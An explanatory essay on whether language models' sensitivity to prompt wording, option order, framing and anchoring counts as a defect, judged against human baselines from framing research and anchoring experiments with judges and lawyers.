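# Using human robustness as a baseline for judging whether an AI model's sensitivities are defects

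## The argument from human robustness

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written instruction, or prompt. Companies and researchers use these models to grade answers, label posts, fill in surveys and advise on decisions. Evaluators test how reliable the answers are by making a small change to the prompt, called a perturbation, and checking whether the answers change. Any change in the answers that the perturbation causes is a sensitivity. A model is invariant, or robust, to a perturbation if its answers stay the same or change by less than a stated threshold.

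Many perturbations change only surface features, such as spelling, layout or the order of the options. When these perturbations change a model's answers, evaluators often call the sensitivity a defect because they assume people would have answered the same way both times. That assumption needs checking, because psychologists have known for more than forty years that people's answers also depend on wording.

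Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, asked five openly available models to rate how offensive a text is using five labels. One version of the prompt listed the labels from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive", and another reversed the order. The models' ratings shifted even though the text and the meaning of each label stayed the same. The shift was generally larger than after other small edits, such as replacing "rate" with a synonym.

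In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) measured a similar shift. They had six models grade texts on a five-point scale and rotated the list of scores so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A model that ignored position would therefore pick each position 20% of the time. When grading summaries of news articles, Gemma-3-27B picked the last score listed 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite preference. When the grades were used to choose among several candidate answers, changing only the order of the scores changed the winner on 15% to 41% of prompts.

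These models are usually judged defective on the grounds that people would not behave this way. Li and colleagues remark that researchers largely assume such brittleness is unique to models and have hardly tested the assumption. Some studies rely on it when they classify perturbations. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, gave nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They treated typos and paraphrases as changes that typically don't affect people, but did not test this on people. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) makes a similar comparison. Reversing the response scale moved the models' average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the paper cites older survey research to describe order effects in human surveys as "generally modest".

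### The argument in steps

Written out, the reasoning has four steps.

1. The perturbation is irrelevant to the task.
2. People do not respond to it.
3. The model does respond to it.
4. Therefore the model is defective.

To assess step 4, we call a sensitivity defective if it makes a system worse at its intended task, as judged by a stated norm.

An evaluator decides whether a change is irrelevant (step 1) by analysing what the task requires. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, a 1986 paper by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, gives the classic principle that changes of form that don't affect the outcomes shouldn't affect the choice. Two versions count as the same problem if the decision maker, on reflection, would regard them as alternative descriptions of one problem. Reversed labels easily meet this criterion, but other rewordings are harder to classify because a speaker's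 choice between two seemingly equivalent phrases can itself carry information.

The claim that people do not respond (step 2) needs a human baseline, meaning the measured or assumed response of a stated group of people to the same perturbation. Some evaluators take a published baseline from earlier studies. Others measure a matched baseline, giving people the same items, instructions and perturbations that the model received. Intuition is a poor substitute for either. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues tested a belief behind earlier criticism of models, that people would do badly when given irrelevant instructions. Critics had taken the models' good performance under such instructions as a sign that models do not read prompts as people do. The people in the experiment reliably ignored the irrelevant instructions and did the underlying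 task well, much as the models had. Surprisingly, the people in Li and colleagues' study also shifted when the labels were reversed, though less than the models did.

To show that the model responds to the perturbation (step 3), an evaluator runs the model on both versions of the prompt. This is the easiest step of the argument to support, but the evaluator still has to separate the effect of the perturbation from the model's ordinary variation.

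The inference to the conclusion in step 4 needs a norm that none of the earlier steps supplies. The human comparison also seems unnecessary if the change really is irrelevant and the task demands consistent answers, since the model's response to the change is then already a fault, whatever people do. The comparison is more useful when irrelevance is in doubt, because people's indifference to a change is some evidence that the change does not matter. Human robustness could also serve as a standard in its own right, which is a stronger and more disputed use.

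### Four possible results

People may or may not respond to a perturbation, and the same goes for the model. The examples in this table are invented illustrations.

| People | Model | Everyday example | Tempting verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | A request for a recipe, with or without "please" | Both are robust, and there is nothing to report |
| Shift | Steady | A price tag with a higher, crossed-out price: shoppers value the jacket more, the model does not | The model is more rational than people |
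| Steady | Shift | A misspelt word in a customer survey: customers give the same star rating, the model a different one | The model is defective |
| Shift | Shift | Minced beef with the label "75% lean" or "25% fat": both rate the lean version higher | The model has a human-like bias |

The argument from human robustness applies only where the model's answers shift and people's do not. A model that shifts just as much on a question where people also shift, such as the minced beef one, is judged less harshly, though its own behaviour is no different. Researchers who want models to stand in for survey respondents may even count the resemblance in its favour. Rupprecht and colleagues found that all nine of their models favoured an answer more when it came last in the list, and they called this a human-like bias because survey respondents can also favour late options. A bias can be called human-like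 without matching the human effect in size. *QSTN* (2025) reports a more than twentyfold increase for one of the nine models, Llama-3.1-8B.

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States the same choices between pairs of gambles, varying the order of the gambles and whether the wording described gains or losses. Among the leading models, those trained for mathematical reasoning, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, barely reacted to either change, while conversational models such as GPT-4.1 reacted strongly to both. People's choices were much closer to those of the reasoning models, so on these items only the conversational models look defective by the human standard. However, the study used only three basic pairs of gambles, and people are far less consistent on the best-known problem of this type.

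### Framing and anchoring

A framing effect occurs when two descriptions of the same facts lead to different choices or judgments. In the standard demonstration, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes.

One group of 152 people read a version that described the outcomes as lives saved. Programme A would save 200 people for certain. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A.

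A separate group of 155 people read the options described in terms of deaths. Under programme C, 400 people would die. Under programme D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22% chose C and 78% chose D.

A and C are the same programme, since 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 deaths, and B and D are the same gamble. All four leave 200 people alive on average. The change in wording alone turned a large majority for the certain option into a large majority for the gamble, and Tversky and Kahneman report the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. They compare it to an error of perspective, because a preference between two options should not reverse when the description changes, just as the relative height of two mountains should not appear to reverse when the viewer moves. By that norm, the people made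 an error. An evaluator who tested a model on this problem and called its shift a defect "because people are robust" would be relying on a false claim about people.

An anchoring effect occurs when a number seen beforehand pulls a numerical judgment towards it. Suppose a model has to grade an answer from 0 to 5, and the prompt mentions that an earlier judge gave 1.5. If the grade is lower than it would have been with an earlier score of 3.5, the earlier score has acted as an anchor. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, in which the earlier score was a random draw between 0 and 3.99, always below the pass mark of 4. The score therefore held no information about the answer, but the model could not detect this because the prompt presented it as a genuine earlier evaluation. A careful human grader might reasonably give a colleague's mark some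 weight, so step 1 is less secure than the random draw suggests.

### How researchers measure a sensitivity

Tversky and Kahneman used a between-subjects design, giving each wording to different people. Because nobody saw both versions, nobody could notice the change in wording and answer consistently on purpose. However, the result describes only groups. It shows that the wording changed the share of people choosing each option, but doesn't identify which individuals would have switched. In a within-subjects design, the same people answer both versions. This reveals individual reversals and usually needs fewer participants, but people may remember their first answer, or something besides the wording may change between the two occasions. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) had 198 students answer four scenarios each,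 with the two gain scenarios always first. The scenarios also covered different topics, so any difference between the students' gain and loss answers could be partly due to order or topic.

The simplest measure of a framing effect is the percentage-point gap, the share choosing an option under one wording minus the share choosing it under the other. For the disease problem the gap is 72 − 22 = 50 points. Because a new sample of students would give a slightly different figure, researchers add a confidence interval. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. With the original numbers, the usual approximation is

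50 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(0.72 × 0.28/152 + 0.22 × 0.78/155) ≈ 50 ± 10,

so the data fit a true gap of anywhere from about 40 to about 60 points.

An interval can also support the claim that an effect is too small to worry about. Chandramouli and Gernand set a threshold of 10 points and counted a model as within it only if the whole 95% interval lay between −10 and +10. This is a strict form of equivalence test, a statistical test of whether an effect lies inside bounds set in advance. Their six models, all from 2024 and 2025 and all answering without a separate reasoning stage, showed gaps of 27 to 79 points between gain and loss wording when they saw only the scenario. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option every time under gain wording and 38% of the time under loss wording. After it had read four cards with further details about the options, its gap was 4 points and the upper end of its interval was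 9.4, just inside the threshold. GPT-4o's gap under the same conditions was 6 points, but the result was inconclusive because its interval extended past 10, so the data did not rule out a gap larger than the threshold.

Ratings and estimates need a different measure, because a half-point shift is relatively larger on a five-point scale than on a hundred-point scale. The standardised effect size *d* divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual answers around their average. If one wording yields an average rating of 3.4, another yields 3.0, and the standard deviation is 0.8, then *d* = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the standard deviation were only 0.2, the same 0.4-point difference would give *d* = 2.

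An evaluator can give a model, unlike a human participant, the identical prompt many times, each time in a new conversation with no memory of the last. The answers may still vary, because a model normally generates text by drawing each next word at random from a set of weighted possibilities. Repeating the prompt therefore produces a distribution of answers rather than a single draw. Li and colleagues collected 100 answers for each item and prompt, Rupprecht and colleagues 25, and Ge and colleagues 10, after finding that 50 made little difference. Thirty answers from one model show how that model behaves on that prompt, but they are not equivalent to answers from thirty respondents, and an interval computed from them provides little information about other prompts.

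Repeated sampling can also show that an effect is real but small. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) drew 33 answers per item, with the options in both orders. In 82.7% of item-model pairs, all 33 answers were the same. Listing an answer first raised its share by 2.1 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 2.6). One model, gpt-5-mini, showed much larger order effects in other parts of the study.

An evaluator who runs each prompt only once can mistake random variation for sensitivity. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbers on a grading scale, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", and subtracted each reversed score from 6 to convert it back. They also ran the original prompt a second time. When grading summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave matching scores under the two scales 80.8% of the time and gpt-5.4 did so 81.9% of the time, which makes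 the models look about equally sensitive. But when the prompt was unchanged, Gemma-4-31B matched its own scores 97.7% of the time and gpt-5.4 only 86.2%. Reversing the scale therefore lowered agreement by about 17 points for Gemma-4-31B and about 4 for gpt-5.4. Most of gpt-5.4's apparent sensitivity was variation that it would have shown without any change to the prompt.

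## When a change of wording should not matter

An evaluator who calls a perturbation irrelevant is relying on description invariance, the principle from Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 paper that form alone should not affect a choice. They ranked four rules of rational choice by how hard each is to give up, and considered invariance and dominance essential. Dominance is the rule that a chooser should take an option that is better in one circumstance and at least as good in all the others. Transitivity (someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C) was open to question, and many theorists had already dropped cancellation, the rule that a chooser should ignore any circumstance in which all the options turn out the same.

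Most theories of choice represent a gamble as a list of outcomes and probabilities. The list does not include the wording, so these theories assume invariance without stating it.

Breaking the rule can cost money. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions to make together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73% of people. Combined, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. It is $10 better at the same odds, so preferring the popular pair can't be defended as a matter of taste. When people saw the combined figures, they always picked the better pair.

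That example is unusually clear because we can use arithmetic to check whether two descriptions are equivalent. This is harder to tell in ordinary language.

### What a choice of words gives away

In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, the psychologists Sher and McKenzie (2006) argued that researchers had been using the wrong test of whether two descriptions are equivalent. The usual test was logical equivalence, meaning that if either description is true, the other must be true too. "75% lean" and "25% fat" pass that test, but people don't choose their words at random, so a shopper can infer something from which label was used. Sher and McKenzie proposed a stricter test, information equivalence, which two descriptions pass only if the speaker's choice between them tells the listener nothing relevant to the listener's decision.

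*Framing Effects and Rationality*, by Sher and McKenzie, describes experiments on both speakers and listeners. In one, participants rolled a six-sided die six times and then described the result. Some had a die with five white sides and one black side, and others had the reverse. The experimenters had secretly weighted the dice so that both groups could get similar results. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of participants whose die had one black side described the outcome as "black three out of six", compared with 36% of those whose die had five. Speakers tended to name the color that had turned up more often than they expected.

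Listeners notice this habit. In another experiment, participants had one full glass and one empty glass, and the experimenter asked them to pour water from one to the other and hand over "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup". They handed over the glass that had started out full more often when asked for a half-empty cup than when asked for a half-full one. Similarly, a shopper who doesn't know how much fat minced beef usually contains has some reason to think better of beef that the seller describes as lean.

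Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of such an inference. Suppose a patient thinks there is a 50% chance that her doctor favours a treatment. A doctor who favours it says "90% survive" with probability 0.8 and otherwise says "10% die". A doctor who does not favour it says "90% survive" with probability 0.3. If the patient hears "90% survive", the probability that her doctor favours the treatment is

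(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 73%.

If she hears "10% die", the same calculation gives 0.10 / 0.45, or about 22%. Two patients who hear the same survival rate in different wordings should therefore differ by about 50 percentage points in their beliefs about the doctor's opinion. If the doctor tossed a coin to choose the wording, each sentence is equally likely whatever the doctor thinks, and a patient who knows this should stay at 50%. A patient who hears the survival wording and thinks there is a 50% chance the doctor used a coin should move to about 62%.

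Experimenters assign wordings at random, which is an obvious problem for the defence that a choice of wording carries information. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, accept that random assignment makes the wording uninformative. But participants usually don't know the assignment is random, and they rely on habits that serve them well in conversation. The same reasoning applies to a model when an evaluator's software swaps two phrases in a prompt that reads as if a person had written it. It would not justify a change in the model's answer if the prompt stated that the phrase was chosen at random.

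A more serious limitation is that information leakage may not explain the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie wrote "we do not know" about whether leakage matters in choices between a certain option and a gamble, though they had some suggestive evidence. When participants described the two programmes to a committee in their own words, 81% of those who preferred the certain programme described that programme in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But both groups tended to describe the gamble in mixed terms, with some people saved and others dying. The standard problem uses the same terms for both options, so a listener would need some reason to take "saved" as a hint in favour of the certain option in particular. McKenzie and colleagues know of no study that has established one.

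### Whether people want to be consistent

Kahneman and Tversky could answer doubts about whether two wordings are equivalent with their test of what the decision maker would think on reflection. They reported that people who had given conflicting answers were puzzled and wished to be consistent, but McKenzie and colleagues point out that Kahneman and Tversky published no figures on how many felt this way. A 1993 study by Frisch did report figures for participants whose answers changed between the two versions of the disease problem. Of these, 69% in one experiment and only 47% in another said that both versions should get the same answer.

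In one of their own experiments, McKenzie and colleagues asked participants to rate how lean some minced beef was, first under one label and then under the other ("85% lean" or "15% fat"), and 45% gave different ratings. The researchers then showed everyone the two versions side by side and explained that only the wording differed, but just 15% changed a rating. Participants who had given different ratings scored the reasonableness of doing so at 6.4 on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6, while the others scored it at 3.3. After reading arguments for and against consistency, only 2% changed their beef ratings.

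These opinions are lukewarm, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that the results may depend on how they phrased the arguments. They also cite a study that took a different approach and got rather different results. Still, an evaluator can't assume that people would see two wordings as the same problem on reflection, because quite a few people who reflected did not.

### Reading "200" as "at least 200"

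The psychologist David Mandel challenged the disease problem more directly in 2014. He argued that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 will die". On that reading, the certain option is better in the first version than in the second, so it is sensible to prefer it only in the first.

Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". *Exactly* (Joe and Leif, 2013), a post on the blog Data Colada, summarises his results. With the original wording, 58% of Mandel's participants chose the certain option when it described lives saved and 26% when it described deaths. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap fell from 32 points to 16, but with only about 38 people per group the reduction was not statistically significant. Joe and Leif repeated the procedure with about 98 people per group and found a strong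 framing effect even with "exactly". In another of Mandel's experiments, the effect appeared among participants who took the number as a minimum and disappeared among those who took it as exact. That supports his explanation, though people who read numbers differently may also differ in other ways.

Another way to remove the ambiguity is to describe both sides of the outcome, as in "200 people are saved and 400 people are not saved". Earlier studies, mostly small, had found that this typically eliminated the framing effect. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested it on 1,697 adults in the United States using four scenarios. With the usual incomplete descriptions, participants chose the gamble 23.8% of the time under gain wording and 47.5% under loss wording. With complete descriptions, they chose it 25.0% and 34.9%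 of the time, which still left a gap of about 10 percentage points, down from about 24.

So the incomplete wording probably accounts for much but not all of the standard effect. Even the part that disappears when the description is complete may not be due to an "at least" reading, because a complete description also mentions the good and the bad side together. McKenzie and colleagues add that framing effects also occur in gambles over money, where the reading is implausible. Few people would take a sure gain of $240 to mean $240 or more.

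When people read the two versions differently, the difference matters outside the laboratory too. Yeo argues in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* that survival and mortality wordings may imply different bounds on the true rates. If so, a doctor who picks a wording to steer a patient would be failing in a duty of proper disclosure.

### When no option is best

Both of these challenges rest on the claim that the two descriptions convey different things. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defended some framing effects in 2020 without relying on that claim. He argued that a rational person facing a conflict of values needs to look at the problem from more than one perspective, and that different descriptions bring out different perspectives. A standard example is Sartre's student, who is torn between leaving home to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother. If the student has no principle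 that ranks one duty above the other, he may lean one way when he thinks of the choice as service and the other way when he thinks of it as abandonment, and neither answer need be a mistake.

McKenzie and colleagues extend the point to values that are merely imprecise. Suppose a buyer cares about comfort somewhere between two and three times as much as style. A chair that scores 5 on both is better than one that scores 4 for comfort and 6 for style, since one point of comfort is worth at least two points of style. But the buyer's values don't determine whether it is better than a chair that scores 4 for comfort and 7.5 for style. If the wording of an advertisement tips the choice between those two, the buyer has not chosen a worse chair.

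However, an account this permissive has to be shown to apply in each case. McKenzie and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Bermúdez's theory, note that he applied it to self-control, fairness and cooperation but did not use it to explain simple gambles like the disease problem. It offers no help with the two money decisions above, because anyone who prefers more money to less should rank the popular pair lower. It also offers little help when a model grades essays. A grader who can't decide between a 3 and a 4 may pick either, but a school that needs comparable grades still has a problem if the choice depends on the layout of the form.

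### Numbers as evidence and as starting points

The test of information equivalence also applies to anchors. Plaintiffs with worse injuries presumably tend to ask for more money, so a large demand is some evidence of serious harm, and a juror who raises an award after hearing it may be reasoning correctly. A dice roll is just as likely to produce a high number whether the harm was severe or slight, so by the same formula as in the doctor example, it should not change the award.

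A plaintiff's demand could be evidence, but jurors may not use it that way. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a meta-analysis of 29 studies by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, cites an experiment in which larger demands raised awards without changing how severe participants thought the harm was. If participants had treated the demand as evidence of harm, their view of the harm should have changed too. Absurdly large demands should also damage the plaintiff's credibility if jurors treat them as evidence. Some researchers did find that such demands lowered awards, but others found that awards kept following the demand even at extreme values. A relevant number can justifiably have some influence on a judgment, but the observed influence may be larger than the evidence warrants or have another cause.

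Falk Lieder and colleagues argue in *The Anchoring Bias Reflects Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (2018) that anchoring can be rational even when the anchor is uninformative. In their model, a person starts from the anchor and adjusts step by step towards more plausible values. Each adjustment takes time, and later ones improve the estimate less than earlier ones. It is rational to stop once the time needed for another adjustment outweighs the accuracy it would add, and at that point the estimate is, on average, still too close to the anchor.

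As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the anchor is 100 units away from the answer the person would reach with unlimited time. Each adjustment halves the remaining distance but takes time, which counts as 10 units of error. The sum of error and time is 100 with no adjustments, 60 after one, 45 after two, 42.5 after three and about 46 after four. The person should therefore stop after three, still 12.5 units short. If the time for each adjustment counted as only 2 units, the person should stop after five, about 3 units short.

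This account justifies the method of estimation, but the number from the dice is still irrelevant. How much error it excuses depends on how much time and effort thinking takes, so an error would be less excusable in a model that could easily recheck its answer than in a juror in a hurry. The psychology behind it is also unsettled. Bystranowski and colleagues report that older theories based on insufficient adjustment have lost favour because they fail to explain many experimental results. They describe two more popular explanations and judge that the evidence favours neither. In one, considering the anchor as a possible answer brings supporting facts to mind. In the other, the anchor changes how people use the response scale but not their beliefs about the case.

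### Sorting perturbations

An evaluator can use these arguments to sort perturbations into three classes before running a test. If the meaning is the same and the change carries no information, the answer should stay the same. If the literal meaning is the same but the change is informative, the answer may shift, but no more than the information justifies. If the meaning is different, the evaluator has to work out how the new answer should relate to the old one. Edits of the same type can fall into different classes, as the invented examples in this table show.

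| Perturbation | Same meaning, no information | Same literal meaning, but informative | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | "Recieve" for "receive" in a product review | Many misspellings in a request for an explanation, which may indicate the writer's reading level | "Now" for "not" |
| Option order | A list that the reader knows is in random order | A list that a colleague may have arranged from best to worst | The same list with the instruction "pick the first that applies" |
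| Gain and loss wording | "90% survive" or "10% die", when the patient knows a coin chose the wording | The same two phrases, when the doctor chose the wording | "200 saved", when the reader takes it to mean at least 200 |
| Negation | "The claim is false" or "the claim is not true" | "She did not fail" for "she passed", which suggests that failure was likely | "He should" or "he should not" |
| Changed answer labels | Letters in place of numbers beside the same options | A scale from −5 to 5 in place of 0 to 10, which may suggest that low scores mean failure | "Acceptable" in place of "good" |

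Word order within a sentence can matter a great deal, even though evaluators treat changes of order as meaningless more readily than any other perturbation. They are usually right to do so for a shuffled list of options. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave 597 people a report that girls and boys perform equally well at maths. One version said that girls do as well as boys, which makes boys sound like the standard, and the other said that boys do as well as girls. When asked who is naturally more skilled, 77% of the readers who had not named the key sentences as an influence on their answer chose boys after the first version, and 35% did after the second. Among readers who had named those sentences, the figures were 51% and 29%. People who did better on a separate test of picking up implied messages were more likely to be swayed.

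Here, sensitivity to order is associated with skill at understanding language. That doesn't make the readers' conclusion sound, because the order may reveal what the writer takes for granted, but the report's evidence was that the two groups performed equally well. The patient in the doctor example should be similarly careful, because learning that a doctor favours a treatment is useful only to the extent that the doctor's opinion is worth having.

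Negation shows why an evaluator needs to decide in advance how a model's answers to two wordings should relate. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) note that if two paraphrases might legitimately be read differently, divergent answers are not evidence of failure, so they built their audit around a pair with a known logical relation. They asked 16 models to agree or disagree with proposals about 14 moral dilemmas, such as whether a poor man should rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. One version proposed that he should do it and another that he should not. A model that agrees with the first must disagree with the second. Disagreeing with both is coherent only if the action is permissible but not required, and human coders found only one response of that type in a sample of 198.

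The four smallest models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, agreed with "should" 24% of the time and with "should not" about 23% of the time. They mostly rejected whatever proposal they saw. Elkins and Chun's scoring counts disagreement with "should not" as endorsement of the action, so these models' endorsement rises from 24% to 77%. That rise is good evidence that the models are inconsistent, but poor evidence that they came to favour robbery. Human coders checked a sample that included 102 responses scored this way as endorsements, and judged that 39 of them were not. By their coding, endorsement across all the models was 34% under "should" and 26% under "should not".

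The audit also included a more complicated pair of proposals: that the man should save his daughter "even if it means he must rob the store", and that he should not save her "if it means he must rob the store". The smallest models' endorsement score reached 100% on the second proposal. Elkins and Chun decline to attribute that result to negation, because the sentence also adds a goal and a condition, and a reader who rejects it may be objecting to abandoning the daughter.

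## Anchoring experiments with judges

Judges are among the people most likely to ignore an irrelevant number, because they have legal training, experience of similar cases, and legal rules about which facts count. Psychologists and legal scholars have tested them with vignettes, or written summaries of invented cases. Each participant reads the same facts and decides on a sentence or an award, but the researchers vary one number that should not affect the decision.

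### American judges and a motion without merit

In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich asked 116 US federal magistrate judges how much compensation they would award a person who had lost the use of their legs after being hit by a truck. One group also read that the defendant had asked the court to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000, the legal minimum for bringing this type of dispute to a federal court. The motion had no merit, since the injuries were obviously worth far more. The $75,000 came from a statute, so it was not evidence about this plaintiff. Judges who did not see the motion awarded $1,249,000 on average, and those who did awarded $882,000. The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges* puts the reduction at 29.38%.

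The same three researchers later ran four more experiments with over 600 trial judges in three countries. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) reports that the unit of time affected the length of the sentences judges gave. Judges who gave a sentence in years averaged 9.7 years, while those who gave it in months averaged the equivalent of 5.5 years. The unit is almost purely a surface feature, since 24 months is the same sentence as two years.

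In another of the experiments, researchers told some judges about a legal cap on damages. A cap should lower any award that would have exceeded it and leave the rest unchanged, but judges who knew about the cap awarded more than those who didn't. In their meta-analysis of legal anchoring, Bystranowski and colleagues calculate this effect as *d* = 0.46 for 112 Canadian judges and 0.95 for 58 American ones. Judges also gave different sentences depending on which of two criminal cases they saw first.

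The remaining experiment used a plaintiff who mentioned an award from a court television show. The Law Project reports that one such mention raised compensation by 700%, but that figure overstates the effect's reliability. Bystranowski and colleagues calculated *d* = 0.69 for a 2009 experiment of this kind with 82 judges in government agencies. For the 2015 experiment, they calculated only 0.33 for a low number and 0.14 for a high one, and the interval for the high number included zero. A few very large awards can produce a large percentage difference even when the groups overlap a great deal.

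### German lawyers, a journalist and a pair of dice

The most famous result comes from *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), by the psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack. They ran three sentencing experiments, each with a less relevant anchor than the last.

In the first experiment, legal professionals read about a rape case and then considered a journalist's question about whether the sentence would be higher or lower than one year. For other participants, the figure was three years.

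The second experiment used the case of a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. The prosecutor demanded either three or nine months on probation, and the instructions explained that the number was random and reflected no legal expertise. Participants first said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and then chose a sentence. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes these participants as practising judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience.

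Participants might not have believed that the number was random, so in the third experiment they threw dice and wrote the total on their questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand. The researchers had loaded the dice so that the total was always three or nine. Of these participants, 79% said that the number was not relevant to their decision, yet those who threw a nine gave longer sentences than those who threw a three.

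The people who threw the dice were junior lawyers with their first practical experience of criminal courts. Englich calls them "judges" when reporting the result because they were playing that role, which may be why later accounts often describe it as an experiment on judges.

| Experiment | Participants | Anchors | Average decision | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meritless motion | 116 US federal magistrate judges | No number, or $75,000 | $1,249,000 or $882,000 | 0.42 |
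| Journalist's question | 42 German legal professionals | 1 or 3 years | About 25 or 33 months | 0.83 |
| Random demand | 39 German judges and prosecutors | 3 or 9 months | About 4 or 6 months | 0.71 |
| Dice | 52 German junior lawyers | 3 or 9 months | About 5 or 8 months | 0.80 |

The effect sizes in the table come from Bystranowski and colleagues. The German samples are all small, so the estimates are rough. The 95% interval for the dice experiment runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.4. The interval for the random-demand experiment, the only one of the three German experiments known to have tested experienced professionals, starts barely above zero.

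Englich and Mussweiler had found similar effects in 2001, using a rape case and sentencing demands of 12 or 34 months. One sample was 19 young trial judges who, according to the teaching site InThinking, had served for about nine months on average. In another version, a first-year computer science student played the prosecutor. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack report in *Anchoring effect* that judges who considered the student's higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021) note in *Combined Anchoring* that one of the 2001 samples had an average of fifteen years' experience, but that sample had only 16 people, and the interval for its effect includes zero.

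The samples are also too small to support the claim, often made about these results, that expertise makes no difference. The random demand moved experienced professionals by *d* = 0.71, and the dice moved junior lawyers by 0.80. The difference is 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.86. Experienced judges could be far less or far more susceptible than junior lawyers, and these two experiments would probably not have detected it. Englich did find that experienced judges were much more certain of their decisions than junior lawyers were.

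### Whether the task creates the effect

Imhoff and Nickolaus object that several of these experiments asked participants to compare the anchor with the right sentence before deciding. A real judge doesn't have to consider whether a journalist's figure is too high. A person who has just called a demand of nine months "too high" may also choose a sentence slightly below nine months to stay consistent.

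Englich tested trainee lawyers in an experiment published in 2005, in which a spectator shouted either "Give him five years" or "Set him free" into the courtroom. According to Imhoff and Nickolaus, the experiment shows that anchoring can disappear when participants don't have to evaluate the demand. The two effects that Bystranowski and colleagues list for it are indeed very different, at *d* = 0.92 and *d* = 0.16. The American motion to dismiss may have influenced judges in a similar way, because they can't rule on it without asking whether the case is worth more than $75,000. That comparison, though, is part of a judge's normal work.

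Imhoff and Nickolaus therefore left the comparison out of their own preregistered experiment. They gave 475 German law students a file on a man who had killed another man with a bottle in a bar. The prosecution demanded either 8 years and 9 months or 12 years and 9 months, and the defence proposed either 2 years and 3 months or 6 years and 3 months. Both sides' numbers influenced the sentence, and it made no difference which side spoke first. So anchoring doesn't depend on an artificial question when the numbers come from the parties.

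A prosecutor's demand, like a plaintiff's, may be evidence, and the researchers accept that judges could be rational to follow it. The legal experiments share this difficulty because anchors that occur in court are seldom clearly irrelevant, so an experiment that needs a clearly irrelevant anchor has to use something like a dice roll, which would never occur in court.

### What the legal experiments show together

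Bystranowski and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies and usually gives more weight to the larger ones. It covered 93 effects from 29 studies of legal decisions, with 8,549 participants. Only 2,177 counted as legal professionals, including 244 law students. The rest were laypeople, mostly acting as jurors.

In studies that compared an anchor with no anchor, the average effect was *d* = 0.58 (interval 0.44 to 0.73). In studies that compared a high anchor with a low one, it was 0.91 (0.69 to 1.12). The second figure should be larger because the two anchors pull answers in opposite directions. Bystranowski and colleagues add that people who see no anchor may think of one themselves, which makes their answers more varied and the effect smaller in standard deviations. A comparison of a model with people should use the same design for both, because the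 design alone can raise *d* by about half.

Professionals showed slightly smaller average effects than laypeople, both in studies with a control group (0.49 versus 0.64) and in studies without one (0.84 versus 0.94), but neither difference was statistically significant. Effects also varied widely between experiments on similar people. Experienced international arbitrators, who settle disputes between investors and states, showed an effect of 1.75 in one experiment and 0.03 in part of another.

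The relevance of the anchor made little difference. With a control group, the effect was 0.52 for irrelevant anchors, 0.57 for numbers supplied by one of the parties and 0.59 for clearly relevant numbers. However, the "irrelevant" anchors included inadmissible evidence, awards in unrelated cases, a journalist's suggestion and the cost of renovating a courtroom, so 0.52 is not an estimate of the effect of random numbers.

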